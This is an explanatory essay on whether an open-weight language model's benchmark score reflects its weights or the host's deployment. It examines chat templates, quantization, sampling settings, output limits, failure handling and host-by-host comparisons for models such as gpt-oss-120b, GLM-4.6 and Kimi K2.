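# Open-model benchmark scores: a property of the weights or of the deployment

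## What lies between published weights and a benchmark score

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the billions of learned numbers the model uses to predict what comes next in a text. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and run the model. Many companies, called hosts, run these models on their own machines and sell access by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Buyers compare models largely by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A model's score is the share of tasks it gets right.

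For open models, it is unclear what a benchmark score describes. The developer runs the benchmark on its own setup and publishes the score. Other companies then run the same weights, and their customers sometimes get worse answers than the score led them to expect. One view is that the published score is the model's real score and any shortfall is due to bad hosting. Another is that the real score is whatever users get, because a score that no available service achieves is of little use. People have to choose between these views, at least for the task at hand, when they try to reproduce a published result, compare an open model with a closed one (which only its developer and chosen partners run), or judge whether a release is safe.

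Producing a benchmark score from published weights requires running many other components, which belong to several different parties.

### From a question to a grade

GPQA Diamond is a convenient example because it is simple. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The questions come from a larger set of 448. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), only questions that two experts both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong were selected. Suppose the question is about organic chemistry and the right answer is C. The model is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Stronger open models now exist, but many hosts sell this one and people have measured it often.

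The harness, the evaluator's code that wraps each question in an instruction, comes first. There is no standard instruction. The research organisation Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run GPQA Diamond and found a different setup in each. One prompt calls for step-by-step thinking and a final line with "Answer:" and a letter; another calls for just the letter. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings on gpt-oss, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference it could not distinguish from chance on so few questions. So the wording seems to matter little for a modern reasoning model and a plain question. The harness matters much more when it also provides tools and lets the model work in steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Epoch AI reports that changing this surrounding software alone moved results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi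 K2 Thinking.

The harness then sends the prompt over the internet, either to one host's programming interface (its API) or to a router, a service that puts many hosts behind one address. OpenRouter's *provider routing* documentation says that by default the router picks a host at random for each request, with odds that depend on price, speed and reliability. An evaluator who leaves the default on may therefore spread 198 questions over several hosts and get a score that doesn't represent any one of them. Pinning one host prevents this. A less noticeable problem is that, by default, a host can receive a request with settings it does not support and ignore them. gpt-oss has a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Epoch AI found that Amazon's service did not get the right value from OpenRouter, and the model performed the same at all three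 levels. Microsoft had a similar fault in its own serving software. Willison's (2025) *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* recounts that an old software version on Azure ran every request at medium effort until Microsoft fixed it. The effort level can change a score substantially. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives gpt-oss-120b 78.2% on GPQA Diamond at high effort and 67.2% at low.

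A language model continues a string of tokens, so the host has to turn each conversation into one string using a chat template, which adds special markers to show where the user stops and the model starts. The developer sets the template during training, and the host has to apply it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide shows that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B need different markers even though they were built from the same base model, and warns that the wrong ones make performance "drastically worse". If the host omits the marker that opens the reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own format, harmony, and OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* tells hosts that they must translate ordinary requests into it correctly.

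Next the inference engine, software such as vLLM or SGLang, loads the weights and runs the model. The host decides nearly everything at this stage, and its main choice is precision, the number of bits used for each number. The common 16-bit format BF16 is coarse enough to store 1.00012 as 1.0. Because the machine rounds as it adds, the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and that order depends on the type and number of chips and on how many requests the host processes together. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that these small differences can change benchmark scores. In one of their examples, a model gave "know" a 49.75% probability of being the next word and "have" 43.91%. On another run the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model chose "have" instead. After a change like this, a reasoning model can follow a different argument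 to a different answer. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, always taking the most likely token. On AIME 2024, a short mathematics contest, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 points in BF16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic. On MATH500, a longer set, the standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point.

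A host can also change the precision deliberately by quantizing the model, which means storing or computing the weights with fewer bits than the developer released them in. Hosts do this to save money. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) points out that models of 9 to 20 billion weights need a data-center chip in BF16, while a quantized copy fits on a consumer card. The harm varies a lot. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report by the developers of an open model family, calls 8-bit versions near-lossless, but a 4-bit format in the attention layers of the 8-billion-weight model produced outputs that were not numbers. A low-bit model has not always been quantized by its host. OpenAI published most of gpt-oss only in a 4-bit format, MXFP4, and Microsoft Azure's *gpt oss 120B* page explains that the developer trained those layers in it. MXFP4 is therefore the model's native precision, and a host that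 serves the model in that format has not reduced its precision.

At each step, the engine computes a probability for every possible next token, and the sampling settings determine how the software picks one. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding). At higher temperatures it draws at random, and less likely tokens are chosen more often as the temperature rises. The developer usually recommends a temperature and the evaluator requests one, but the host may not apply it. If the model gives the correct answer, C, a probability of 60%, greedy decoding gets the question right every time, while sampling at temperature 1 gets it right six times in ten. Temperature can also change the average score across a test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works out the case of a true/false test where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between one third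 and one. With the same weights, going from temperature 1 to 0 raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

Limits on output length can also affect the score. The evaluator requests a maximum number of output tokens, and the host imposes its own limit. According to Epoch AI, gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, and Epoch had to drop several hosts from its test because their limits were lower. Other hosts cut answers off below the limit they advertised. A response cut off during reasoning contains no final answer to score, even if the reasoning was going well.

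The evaluator again controls the last two steps. The harness searches the reply for the answer, typically with a text pattern, and a pattern that expects "Answer: C" can miss a reply that ends "so the third option is correct". The harness then compares the letter with the key. The evaluator must also decide how to score requests that return an error and no text. In its comparison of hosts, Epoch AI retried failed questions up to three times and marked them wrong if the errors persisted. For its public benchmarking hub, it normally makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a score. The two rules give different scores for the same replies from the same host. Both are sensible, because errors from an overloaded host affect its customers but are irrelevant to someone studying the model.

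### Three arguments, one of them usually missing

It helps to write the score as S(w, d, h). Here w stands for the weights, meaning one exact set of files (a checkpoint). The harness is h: prompts, tools, answer extraction and grading. Everything else that it takes to get an answer is the deployment, d, which covers hardware, inference engine, precision, chat template, sampling settings, limits and interface. Temperature belongs in d even though the harness asks for it, because the host has the last word. If p_i is the chance that question i ends in a correct grade under a given w, d and h, then on GPQA Diamond

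S(w, d, h) = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_198) / 198.

People who write "the model's score" write as if the score S depended only on the weights w. They often name the harness, or at least the benchmark, but they tend not to mention the deployment d. The question for the rest of the inquiry is therefore which d they mean and who chose it.

gpt-oss-120b shows how easily the d drops out. OpenAI published 80.1% on GPQA Diamond without tools. OpenRouter's page *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b* shows 78.2% from Artificial Analysis at high effort and 78.5% from Vals AI, another evaluator, and does not say which deployment produced either. The same page offers the model from 20 hosts. OpenAI chose the d behind the first number and the two evaluators chose theirs. A customer who clicks on the cheapest host gets a d that may match none of these.

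Sometimes the evaluator does not know d either. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing models, acknowledges that some of the site's hosts may serve lower-precision versions without disclosing it. OpenRouter lets buyers filter hosts by precision, and one option is "unknown".

A reference score is S under the deployment that the developer specifies or uses itself. A served score is S measured at a stated time through one named endpoint, meaning one service address at one host.

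### How exact a score is

What an evaluator reports is an estimate of S. Run the same test twice and the number moves, because sampling is random and because 198 questions are few. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, puts it as a matter of principle: the result is a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity and must not be mistaken for the quantity. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller gives the standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth, as

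SE = √( s(1 − s) / n ),

where s is the observed score and n the number of questions. At 90% on 198 questions this is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from roughly 86% to 94%. At 80% the standard error is 2.8 points, so the three figures for gpt-oss-120b above, which lie within 2 points of one another, give no reason to think that the deployments behind them differed at all.

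The formula accounts for randomness in both the choice of questions, treating the 198 as a sample from a large pool of similar ones, and the model's answers. Asking every question several times reduces only the randomness from the answers. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly, two attempts per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

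In a comparison between hosts, every host faces the same 198 questions, so the draw of questions largely cancels out of the difference, and repeated runs are nearly all that is needed to make the comparison precise. OpenAI checks gpt-oss implementations with eight attempts per GPQA question. At a score of 90%, that leaves at most about 0.75 points of answer noise in each host's score. Repeats cannot correct for an error in the deployment d, such as a broken chat template, because more runs only give a more exact estimate of the model's score with that error.

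Lowering the temperature to remove the noise isn't a good idea either. Miller advises against it unless the lower temperature is what one wants to study, because it changes what is being measured. The rounding experiments also show that runs may still disagree at a lower temperature.

### Why the question is recent

When a model runs only on its developer's machines, the developer controls the whole deployment. It picks the precision and applies its own template, and customers who want to check the published score must use its service. Their results can still differ from that score if the developer tests with settings it does not sell or changes the service later. But one company is responsible for any difference, so few people have had reason to ask whose score it was.

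Publishing the weights ends this arrangement. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes how released models become endpoints at many companies, each with its own prices, context windows, protocol details and quantization choices. Willison says the developer gives these hosts a set of weights plus "loose instructions" for running them on one platform. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) notes that popular models such as Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b commonly have 20 or more hosts, often with two or more variants each. Some releases have fewer. Artificial Analysis lists eight hosts for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, including DeepSeek itself. Its *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers 15 hosts, none of which is OpenAI, the company that published the 80.1% score.

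Even a model's developer may not know how good the answers from outside hosts are. Apertus's developers measured how fast five outside hosts served its 70-billion-parameter model. They also wanted to compare answer quality, but their report leaves that comparison open because most of their benchmarks need direct access to the model's probabilities, which an ordinary chat service may not provide.

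## How far scores differ between hosts running the same weights

A host's customers see only its replies, so in most comparisons the evaluator sends every host the same questions with the same requested settings and compares the scores. Epoch AI did this on GPQA Diamond with five open models: gpt-oss-120b at its three reasoning levels, Z.ai's GLM-4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 0905 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Evaluators usually run this benchmark 8 to 32 times, but because of the cost Epoch AI ran it four times at each host and averaged the results. OpenRouter paid for the credits on its own platform, and it has a commercial interest in how hosts look because it makes its money by sending them customers. Epoch AI states that it kept full editorial control, and several of its findings reflect badly on requests sent through OpenRouter.

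Scores differed between hosts for all five models, by varying amounts. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6's scores across 15 hosts ranged from around 80% at Together and Fireworks to below 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud.

A substantial part of the loss came from replies that never arrived or arrived incomplete. Six hosts, including Mancer, Parasail and DeepInfra, rejected requests because of rate limits, especially for GLM-4.6. AtlasCloud and Mancer sometimes returned empty or incomplete replies even though the model had not reached its token limit. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut replies off at a lower limit than they advertised. A few replies took longer than the ten minutes Epoch AI allowed, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

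Epoch AI tested Fireworks both directly and through OpenRouter. Fireworks was among the best hosts for GLM-4.6 when accessed directly, but through OpenRouter it hit rate limits and returned empty or incomplete replies. The weights were presumably the same both times. A single score for "Fireworks" would have hidden this difference, so the route to a host has to count as part of the deployment too.

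Epoch AI also found that hosts served the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. It considers this typical of new releases, which have bugs that developers and hosts fix over time. Heavy demand may add to the problem, since many of the failures were due to rate limits. This is a problem for independent evaluators, who want to publish scores as soon as a model comes out.

GPQA Diamond needs only one reply per question, but Epoch AI also ran GLM-4.6 on the retail part of tau-bench, which is a conversation between the model, playing a customer-service agent, and a second model, playing the customer. The same host supplied both models, so a fault could affect either side. Scores on such tests can depend heavily on the interface. Epoch AI cites MiniMax, another developer, which reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own API format and the standard format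 that nearly all hosts offer.

### gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025 to November 2026

Epoch AI tested the hosts at one point in time. Artificial Analysis has a longer record for gpt-oss-120b, whose hosts it began comparing in the month of the model's release. It ran the 30 AIME 2025 problems 32 times on each host at high reasoning effort. Willison reproduced Artificial Analysis's chart of the results on 15 August 2025 and an updated one on 20 August. Both charts show the score of each host's median run. With 30 problems, the median moves in steps of about 3.3 points, so hosts that share the top score of 93.3% (28 problems) may still differ slightly.

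CompactifAI had the lowest score on the first chart, 36.7%, but it sells heavily compressed versions of open models. Its customers get a different checkpoint, so its score is not a fair example of how hosting affects results. The other hosts ranged from 80.0% to 93.3%, a difference of four problems. Five days later, the score for Azure, which had been ignoring the requested reasoning effort, had risen from 80.0% to 93.3%. Groq's had risen from 86.7% to 93.3%, and Amazon's had slipped from 83.3% to 80.0%.

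Amazon also trailed on other tests. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, a blog post by ndurner, relays results from Artificial Analysis. Amazon was 6.3 points behind the leading host on GPQA Diamond with 16 runs, and 4.9 points behind on IFBench, a test of following instructions. A different host led on each benchmark, as one would expect if the good hosts were about equal and chance decided which came first.

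In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a broader measure, the Endpoint Accuracy Index. Artificial Analysis runs the official weights itself, following the developer's instructions, and reports each endpoint's result as a percentage of its own. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes the reference deployment for gpt-oss-120b, which uses eight Nvidia B200 chips, the SGLang engine and the native MXFP4 format. The index gives equal weight to three tests:

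- BFCL-500 has 500 tool-calling tasks, in which the model has to ask a program to do something, such as look up an order. Artificial Analysis runs it three times.
- HLE-250 has 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Artificial Analysis runs it ten times.
- AA-LCR-25 has 25 questions about long documents, with around 100,000 tokens of input each. Artificial Analysis runs it ten times.

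Artificial Analysis chose these subsets to reveal differences between endpoints and gave extra weight to hard tasks. The same endpoints would probably score closer together on an ordinary mix of questions.

A score given as a percentage of the reference is easy to mistake for a difference in points. On BFCL-500, the reference deployment scores 37% and some endpoints score 22%, which is 15 points lower but only 59% of the reference score. If such an endpoint matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be (59 + 100 + 100) / 3, or about 86%.

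By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* showed 15 hosts scoring between 78% and 104% of the reference. Ten of them were also on the August 2025 charts.

| Host | AIME 2025 median, 15 Aug 2025 | AIME 2025 median, 20 Aug 2025 | Index, Nov 2026 (reference = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Nebius (Base) | 93.3% | 93.3% | 102% |
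| DeepInfra | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% | 97% |
| Novita | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% | 78% |

The five newcomers (Baseten, CoreWeave, Crusoe, SambaNova and Scaleway) all scored between 98% and 100%.

Amazon went from the bottom of the August 2025 chart to the top of the list, so it evidently fixed the problem. Google Vertex was near the bottom both times. Together AI fell from the top group to second-last, but its service did not necessarily get worse, because the AIME test involved neither tools nor long documents and Together AI may have been weak at those all along. A host's rank on one test is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another, even for the same model.

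Some of the causes are settings that a host could change. Artificial Analysis found that some gpt-oss-120b endpoints produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same requested effort, and that some had context windows too short for the long documents. For GLM-5.2, a newer model, the endpoints with the tightest output limits scored no more than half the reference score on HLE-250. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints, however, were statistically level with the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it. This complicates Epoch AI's finding about new models, because DeepSeek V4 Pro came out well after gpt-oss-120b but had more consistent hosts.

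### Agreement with the developer's own service

Artificial Analysis marks each tool call against a known solution. Moonshot AI's K2 Vendor Verifier instead measures how closely other hosts' tool use matches that of Moonshot AI's own service. Moonshot AI extended the test to K2 Thinking in November 2025, as it announced in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*.

The test sends a host conversations in which the model may either call a tool or reply in plain text. Its main measure, as the documentation of the evaluation toolkit EvalScope explains, is the F1 score of the decision to call a tool, with the decisions of Moonshot's own API as the baseline. Let B be the number of requests on which both the host and Moonshot's API call a tool, H the number on which only the host does, and M the number on which only Moonshot's API does. Then

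F1 = 2B / (2B + H + M).

Requests on which neither calls a tool do not count. A separate check looks at whether the host's tool calls have the required format.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* lists results for Moonshot's two official endpoints on 4,000 requests. The standard endpoint called a tool 1,286 times and the faster "Turbo" endpoint 1,301 times, with no format errors. Suppose another host also calls a tool 1,286 times, but only 1,000 of those are on the same requests as the standard endpoint. Its F1 is 2,000 / (2,000 + 286 + 286), or 78%, although a simple count of tool calls would show no difference at all. Even Moonshot's two endpoints cannot agree perfectly. If Turbo called a tool on every request where the standard endpoint did, the 15 extra calls would still hold its F1 to 99.4%.

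Third-party hosts fell much further short. ndurner relays similarity gaps of up to 38.45 points for Kimi K2, and of up to 19.08 points for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus compared with its official implementation.

These figures measure how closely a host's behavior matches that of Moonshot's API, not whether it is correct. If a user writes "thanks, that's all" and Moonshot's API needlessly runs another search, a host that just says goodbye loses points even though its reply is better. A host can also make a mistake without losing points. Asked about the weather in Oslo, both services may call the weather tool, but the host may request the weather for Bergen. The host loses no points because both services called a tool and its call was in a valid format. A low similarity score is good evidence that a host's deployment behaves differently from Moonshot's, but finding out how many more tasks fail as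 a result requires grading the tasks.

Moonshot also sells access to Kimi K2 in competition with the hosts it ranks, and its announcement promotes its own API. That is a reason for caution, but others have found the same kind of problem. The vLLM post describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results on that engine, which at first produced very different ones, though the tester had no reason to cut costs. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026) attributes a significant share of the odd scores people reported to users' misuse of sampling settings.

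OpenRouter compared K2 hosts using its customers' real requests. It reports that the frequency and accuracy of tool calls varied between hosts significantly more than standard benchmarks would suggest. It published only a sample of the data. Real traffic shows problems that a fixed test can miss, but different customers may choose different hosts. If programmers favour one host and people who want to chat favour another, the hosts' rates of tool use will differ even if both run the model perfectly.

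### Wrong answers and missing answers

Because Epoch AI counted persistent failures as wrong answers, its host scores combine how often a host answers with how often its answers are right. If a is the share of questions that get an answer and r is the share of those answers that are right, the score is

score with failures counted = a × r.

A host that answers 70% of the questions and gets 86% of those right scores about 60% (0.70 × 0.86), practically the same as a host that answers everything and gets 60% right. When the first host fails to answer, its customers can try again later or pay for a higher rate limit. The second host's customers get a wrong answer four times in ten and may not notice.

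Epoch AI's results for GLM-4.6 probably include many failures to return a complete answer. Mancer and AtlasCloud, the two hosts that scored below 40%, both sent empty or cut-off replies, and Mancer also had rate limits. If a host gets 80% of its completed answers right but completes only half of them, it scores 40%. The low scores accurately describe what Epoch AI received, but they don't show that GLM-4.6 reasoned half as well on those hosts.

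One option is to drop the failures and report r alone. OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard does something similar, since its scores include only successful runs. This works only if failures don't depend on the question, as might be the case when a host rejects every request during a busy minute. Failures can depend on the question because hard questions tend to need longer reasoning, and long answers are the ones that hit an output limit or a timeout.

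Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, half easy and half hard. A model that always finishes its answers gets 96% of the easy ones and 68% of the hard ones right, for a score of 82%. Now suppose a host with a tight output limit cuts off 50 of the easy answers and 250 of the hard ones.

| | Questions | Answered | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 450 | 432 |
| Hard | 500 | 250 | 170 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 602 |

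With failures counted as wrong, the host scores 60.2%. With failures dropped, it scores 602 / 700, or 86%, which is 4 points more than the same model gets without failures. The score is higher because the output limit removed hard questions from the test. If the 300 failures had been random, the host would have answered 350 questions of each kind and got 574 right, and 574 / 700 gives the correct score of 82%. The true bias would probably be larger than 4 points, because the 250 hard questions that ran too long are likely to be harder than the 250 that did not.

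If an evaluator doesn't know why requests failed, the results give only a range for what the model would have scored had it completed every answer. The range runs from a × r, if every missing answer would have been wrong, to a × r + (1 − a), if every one would have been right. In the example, that is 60.2% to 90.2%. The range narrows only when fewer requests fail, so it helps to report the failure rate next to the score, with rate limits and cut-off answers listed separately.

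Artificial Analysis comes close to this. Its index counts a cut-off answer against the endpoint, as the GLM-5.2 results show, and it measures failed requests separately, during its speed tests. If an endpoint has several accuracy runs from the same day, Artificial Analysis uses the one with the fewest errors. The separation matters because an endpoint can fail often and still score well. DeepInfra's gpt-oss-120b endpoint appears to have failed 31.6% of requests in the speed tests, yet it reached 98% of the reference accuracy. If failures were independent, an evaluator who retried three times would lose only 0.316⁴, or about 1%, of the questions. In practice an overloaded host tends to fail several times in a row, so quick retries recover fewer answers than that.

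### Which gaps are larger than chance

In comparisons between hosts on the same questions, the randomness that remains comes from the answers. If two hosts have scores s₁ and s₂ and each gives m answers, chance alone will rarely (about one time in 20) separate them by more than

1.96 × √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₂(1 − s₂)/m ).

This slightly overstates the noise, because a model gets some questions right or wrong every time. The formula gives these limits for the measurements above, leaving out CompactifAI:

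| Comparison | Answers per host | Reported gap | Chance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond | 792 | about 40 points or more | about 4 points |
| Artificial Analysis, gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025 (August 2025) | 960 | 13.3 points | 3 to 4 points |
| Artificial Analysis, gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond (2025) | 3,168 | 6.3 points | about 2 points |
| Artificial Analysis, gpt-oss-120b on BFCL-500 (2026) | 1,500 | 15 points | about 3 points |

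All four gaps are well above the limit, but each is the widest or nearly the widest in its comparison, and the widest of many gaps is always partly due to chance. Even if 15 hosts were exactly equal, their best and worst scores would differ by about 3.5 standard errors on average, which is up to 5 points for Epoch AI's test at a score of 80%.

Gao and colleagues measured 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120b. The best and worst differed by 4.8 points on a composite of several tests and by 9.5 points on AIME 2025. They conclude that the right unit to analyse is the endpoint, not the model. Whether the 9.5-point gap is larger than chance would produce depends on how many times each endpoint was tested. Suppose all 19 were equally good and scored 90% on average. With one run each, chance alone could produce an average gap of up to 20 points between the best and worst, so they could easily differ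 by 9.5. With 32 runs each, the average gap due to chance would be less than 4 points.

Many of the differences in Artificial Analysis's index are probably noise too. The long-document test has only 25 questions, so ten runs give 250 answers. If an endpoint and the reference each scored about 50% on it, chance could separate their scores by up to 9 points, which would move the index by about 6 points. Artificial Analysis narrowed the uncertainty on this test in November 2026, but the ten hosts between 97% and 104% may still be equally good. The results for Google Vertex (78%) and Together AI (81%) are much harder to attribute to chance.

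None of these calculations allow for change over time. If a host is overloaded for an evening, all four of an evaluator's runs may be affected, and the formula will understate the uncertainty. Artificial Analysis dates each result and repeats its tests periodically. OpenRouter pools scores from the last 90 days, which reduces the effect of one bad evening, but a host that fixed a fault last week is still rated partly on scores from before the fix.

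Quantization is often the first cause customers suspect, but much of its effect is too small to detect easily. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* finds that many published accuracy losses from quantization are smaller than the sampling noise of the benchmarks used to measure them. A host could therefore quantize a model carefully, lose a point of accuracy, and look the same as the reference in every comparison described here.

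## The case that the score belongs to the weights

When Microsoft fixed the reasoning-effort fault on Azure, the AIME 2025 score of gpt-oss-120b there rose from 80.0% to 93.3%, although the weights stayed the same. It is natural to say that the model was equally good before and after the fix and that Azure had at first served it badly. The reasoning behind this judgement has four steps:

1. The weights are what the developer made. They are the same files wherever they run, and they will outlast any particular host.
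2. A host can repair a fault in its service without touching the weights.
3. If a score changes while the weights stay the same, the weights did not cause the change.
4. So a faulty host's score describes the host and says nothing about the model.

The weights did not cause Azure's 13-point improvement, but this only explains the difference between the two scores. The 93.3% score also depended on Azure's software, so the argument does not show that it belongs to the weights alone.

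Azure's low score was also a good measurement of the weights at medium reasoning effort, although it was wrongly labeled "high". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives AIME 2025 scores without tools of 50.4% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. Azure's faulty service, stuck at medium effort, had scored the same 80.0%. The exact match is luck, since the Azure figure is a coarse median.

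OpenAI made more than the weights of gpt-oss. It also published two versions of the code for running the model, one simple and one faster, and checked that vLLM's version was correct. If the score belongs to whatever the developer made, it belongs to part of the deployment as well as to the weights.

### A score as a disposition

The main objection to this argument is that weights alone produce no answers. The published gpt-oss-120b checkpoint is about 61 gigabytes of numbers, which produce nothing to grade until someone runs them. Every score, including the developer's own, therefore depends partly on a deployment.

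The best reply is that a score can describe a disposition, meaning what a thing would do under stated conditions. Sugar in a dry box is still soluble, and solubility is a property of the sugar even though testing it takes water. Similarly, an engine's rated output is the power it delivers at a stated speed, on a stated fuel, and at a stated air temperature and pressure. The rating is still true of an engine that delivers less because its fuel is bad, or nothing because it is in a crate.

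For a language model, the equivalent is to fix one deployment d\* and one harness h\* and define

R(w) = S(w, d\*, h\*).

R depends only on the weights, because everything else is now constant. If a host breaks its chat template, its served score falls and R stays the same. This holds even if no host offers d\*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post for a model with 2.8 trillion weights, recommends running it on 64 or more chips linked by very fast connections. Few users could do this themselves, but a score from such a system can still be true of the weights.

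This answers the objection, but it leaves the weights with many scores, because every possible deployment defines its own disposition. For example, gpt-oss-120b scores about 80% on AIME 2025 at medium effort and about 93% at high effort, and it would score close to zero on a host that cut every answer off after ten tokens. These are all facts about the same weights, so anyone who wants to speak of *the* score has to pick one d\* and justify the choice.

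### Who may set the conditions

For engine ratings, standards bodies set the air temperature and pressure, which can be the same for every engine. The maker specifies the fuel and speed, because these depend on how the engine works. A result from a diesel engine tested on petrol would not be considered the engine's rating.

Language models also have requirements like this, because training prepares them for input of a particular form. One example is MiniMax's 23-point difference on tau-bench, which Epoch AI attributed to the interface. In a statement about its model M2, MiniMax (2025) describes a comparison between keeping and discarding the model's earlier reasoning.

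M2 reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes. The model works out that the shop allows only one exchange per order, so it looks up the order to check whether the customer has already used it. When the result comes back, the software has to send the whole conversation to the model again. If the software leaves out the reasoning, the conversation shows the lookup but not the reason for it. The model then has to work out its plan again and may miss the rule about exchanges.

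M2 scored 87 on tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, with the earlier reasoning kept and 64 with it discarded. The scores were 44.0 and 31.4 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-research tasks, and 69.4 and 67.2 on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax does not give the number of runs. The 2.2-point gap on SWE-bench Verified could easily be chance, but the 23-point gap on tau²-bench could not. Even a single run of 100 tasks would rarely produce a gap of more than about 12 points by chance.

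The interface matters because the common Chat Completions format has no standard place for sending reasoning back. MiniMax added a field for this to its own version of the format, so customers can use it and still get the higher score. MiniMax also offers an interface in Anthropic's format, which supports returned reasoning from the start, but it found that many applications using that format leave the reasoning out. The 23 points can therefore be lost even when the host runs the weights perfectly, either because the interface doesn't accept the reasoning or because the harness doesn't send it.

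Other models have different requirements. OpenAI instructs users of gpt-oss to remove the reasoning from past turns of a conversation. The model needs its reasoning while it is calling tools, but only until it gives its final reply. Kimi K3 needs all its reasoning, including that from finished turns. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives the example of a user who asks for three random numbers. The model thinks of five and gives the first three, then the user asks for the other two. Without the old reasoning, the model can only make up new ones. Moonshot's launch post lists this as a limitation and warns that quality may become "highly unstable" if the history is missing.

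An evaluator who wants to treat all models equally might apply one rule to all of them. But K3 and M2 perform worse if old reasoning is discarded, and if everything is kept, gpt-oss gets input that its developer says it should not get. The developer should set these conditions because it knows how it trained the model.

That authority should not extend to every setting. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model card for an earlier Kimi model, reports 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. In "heavy" mode, which runs eight attempts at once and combines them, the same weights score 51.0%. They also score 51.3% without heavy mode if the model can browse Hugging Face, where it may find leaked answers. Moonshot blocked the site for its main result and disclosed all three numbers. But a developer allowed to choose every setting could pick whichever conditions gave the highest score and call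 them the model's proper conditions. The evaluator should decide the number of attempts, the token budget and access to the web, because an evaluator can set them the same way for every model.

Moonshot recommends its own software, Kimi Code, for running K3 as an agent. Such a harness could be seen either as part of what the model needs or as extra help. The choice of harness hardly affects K3's scores. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, K3 gets 67.5 with Kimi Code and 67.3 with a simple public harness. On Moonshot's internal coding benchmark, it gets 72.9 with Kimi Code and 73.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code.

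### When the developer's instructions change

Developers can get their own conditions wrong. Epoch AI lists faults in the reference code and outdated chat templates among the reasons hosts fail to match published scores. Shortly after gpt-oss was released, the host Fireworks AI found a bug in the model's tokenizer logic that affected how conversations became tokens, and shared a fix with the model's other users. Kimi K2's chat template later needed a similar repair on vLLM. These cases raise the question of whether such a correction makes a new model.

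If the model is the weights, correcting the release does not change the model, since the checkpoint is identical before and after. But someone who downloads the corrected release gets different files and different answers. "The same model" can therefore mean the same weights or the same release.

If the correction restores the format that the developer used in training, the old template was a fault in the deployment, like Azure's ignored effort setting, and scores measured with it were too low or too high for the conditions reported with them. If the developer instead adds something new to the template, such as an instruction to check every answer twice, any rise in scores comes from running the same weights under new conditions. The old score remains correct for the old conditions, and anyone reporting either score needs to name the template version.

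A fault of this kind can also affect the developer's published score. Fireworks claims that, after its fixes, gpt-oss scored better on tool-calling benchmarks than OpenAI had reported, and that OpenAI's figures were 5 to 10% too low. This is weak evidence about gpt-oss, because Fireworks was advertising its own paid version of the model and concedes that differences in the test setup may explain the gap. It also cross-checked its results with tau²-bench, while OpenAI's card gives scores for the original tau-bench. Still, an error in the developer's score would matter, because OpenAI tells hosts that they probably have a correct implementation if they pass its tool-calling tests and get benchmark results similar to its own. If OpenAI's results came from a faulty setup, a correct host could fail this check by scoring too high.

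Willison (2025) would like hosts to have a conformance suite, a set of public tests that any host could run to check its implementation. That would reduce the need to trust the developer's score. He points out that such a suite is harder to build because models' answers vary.

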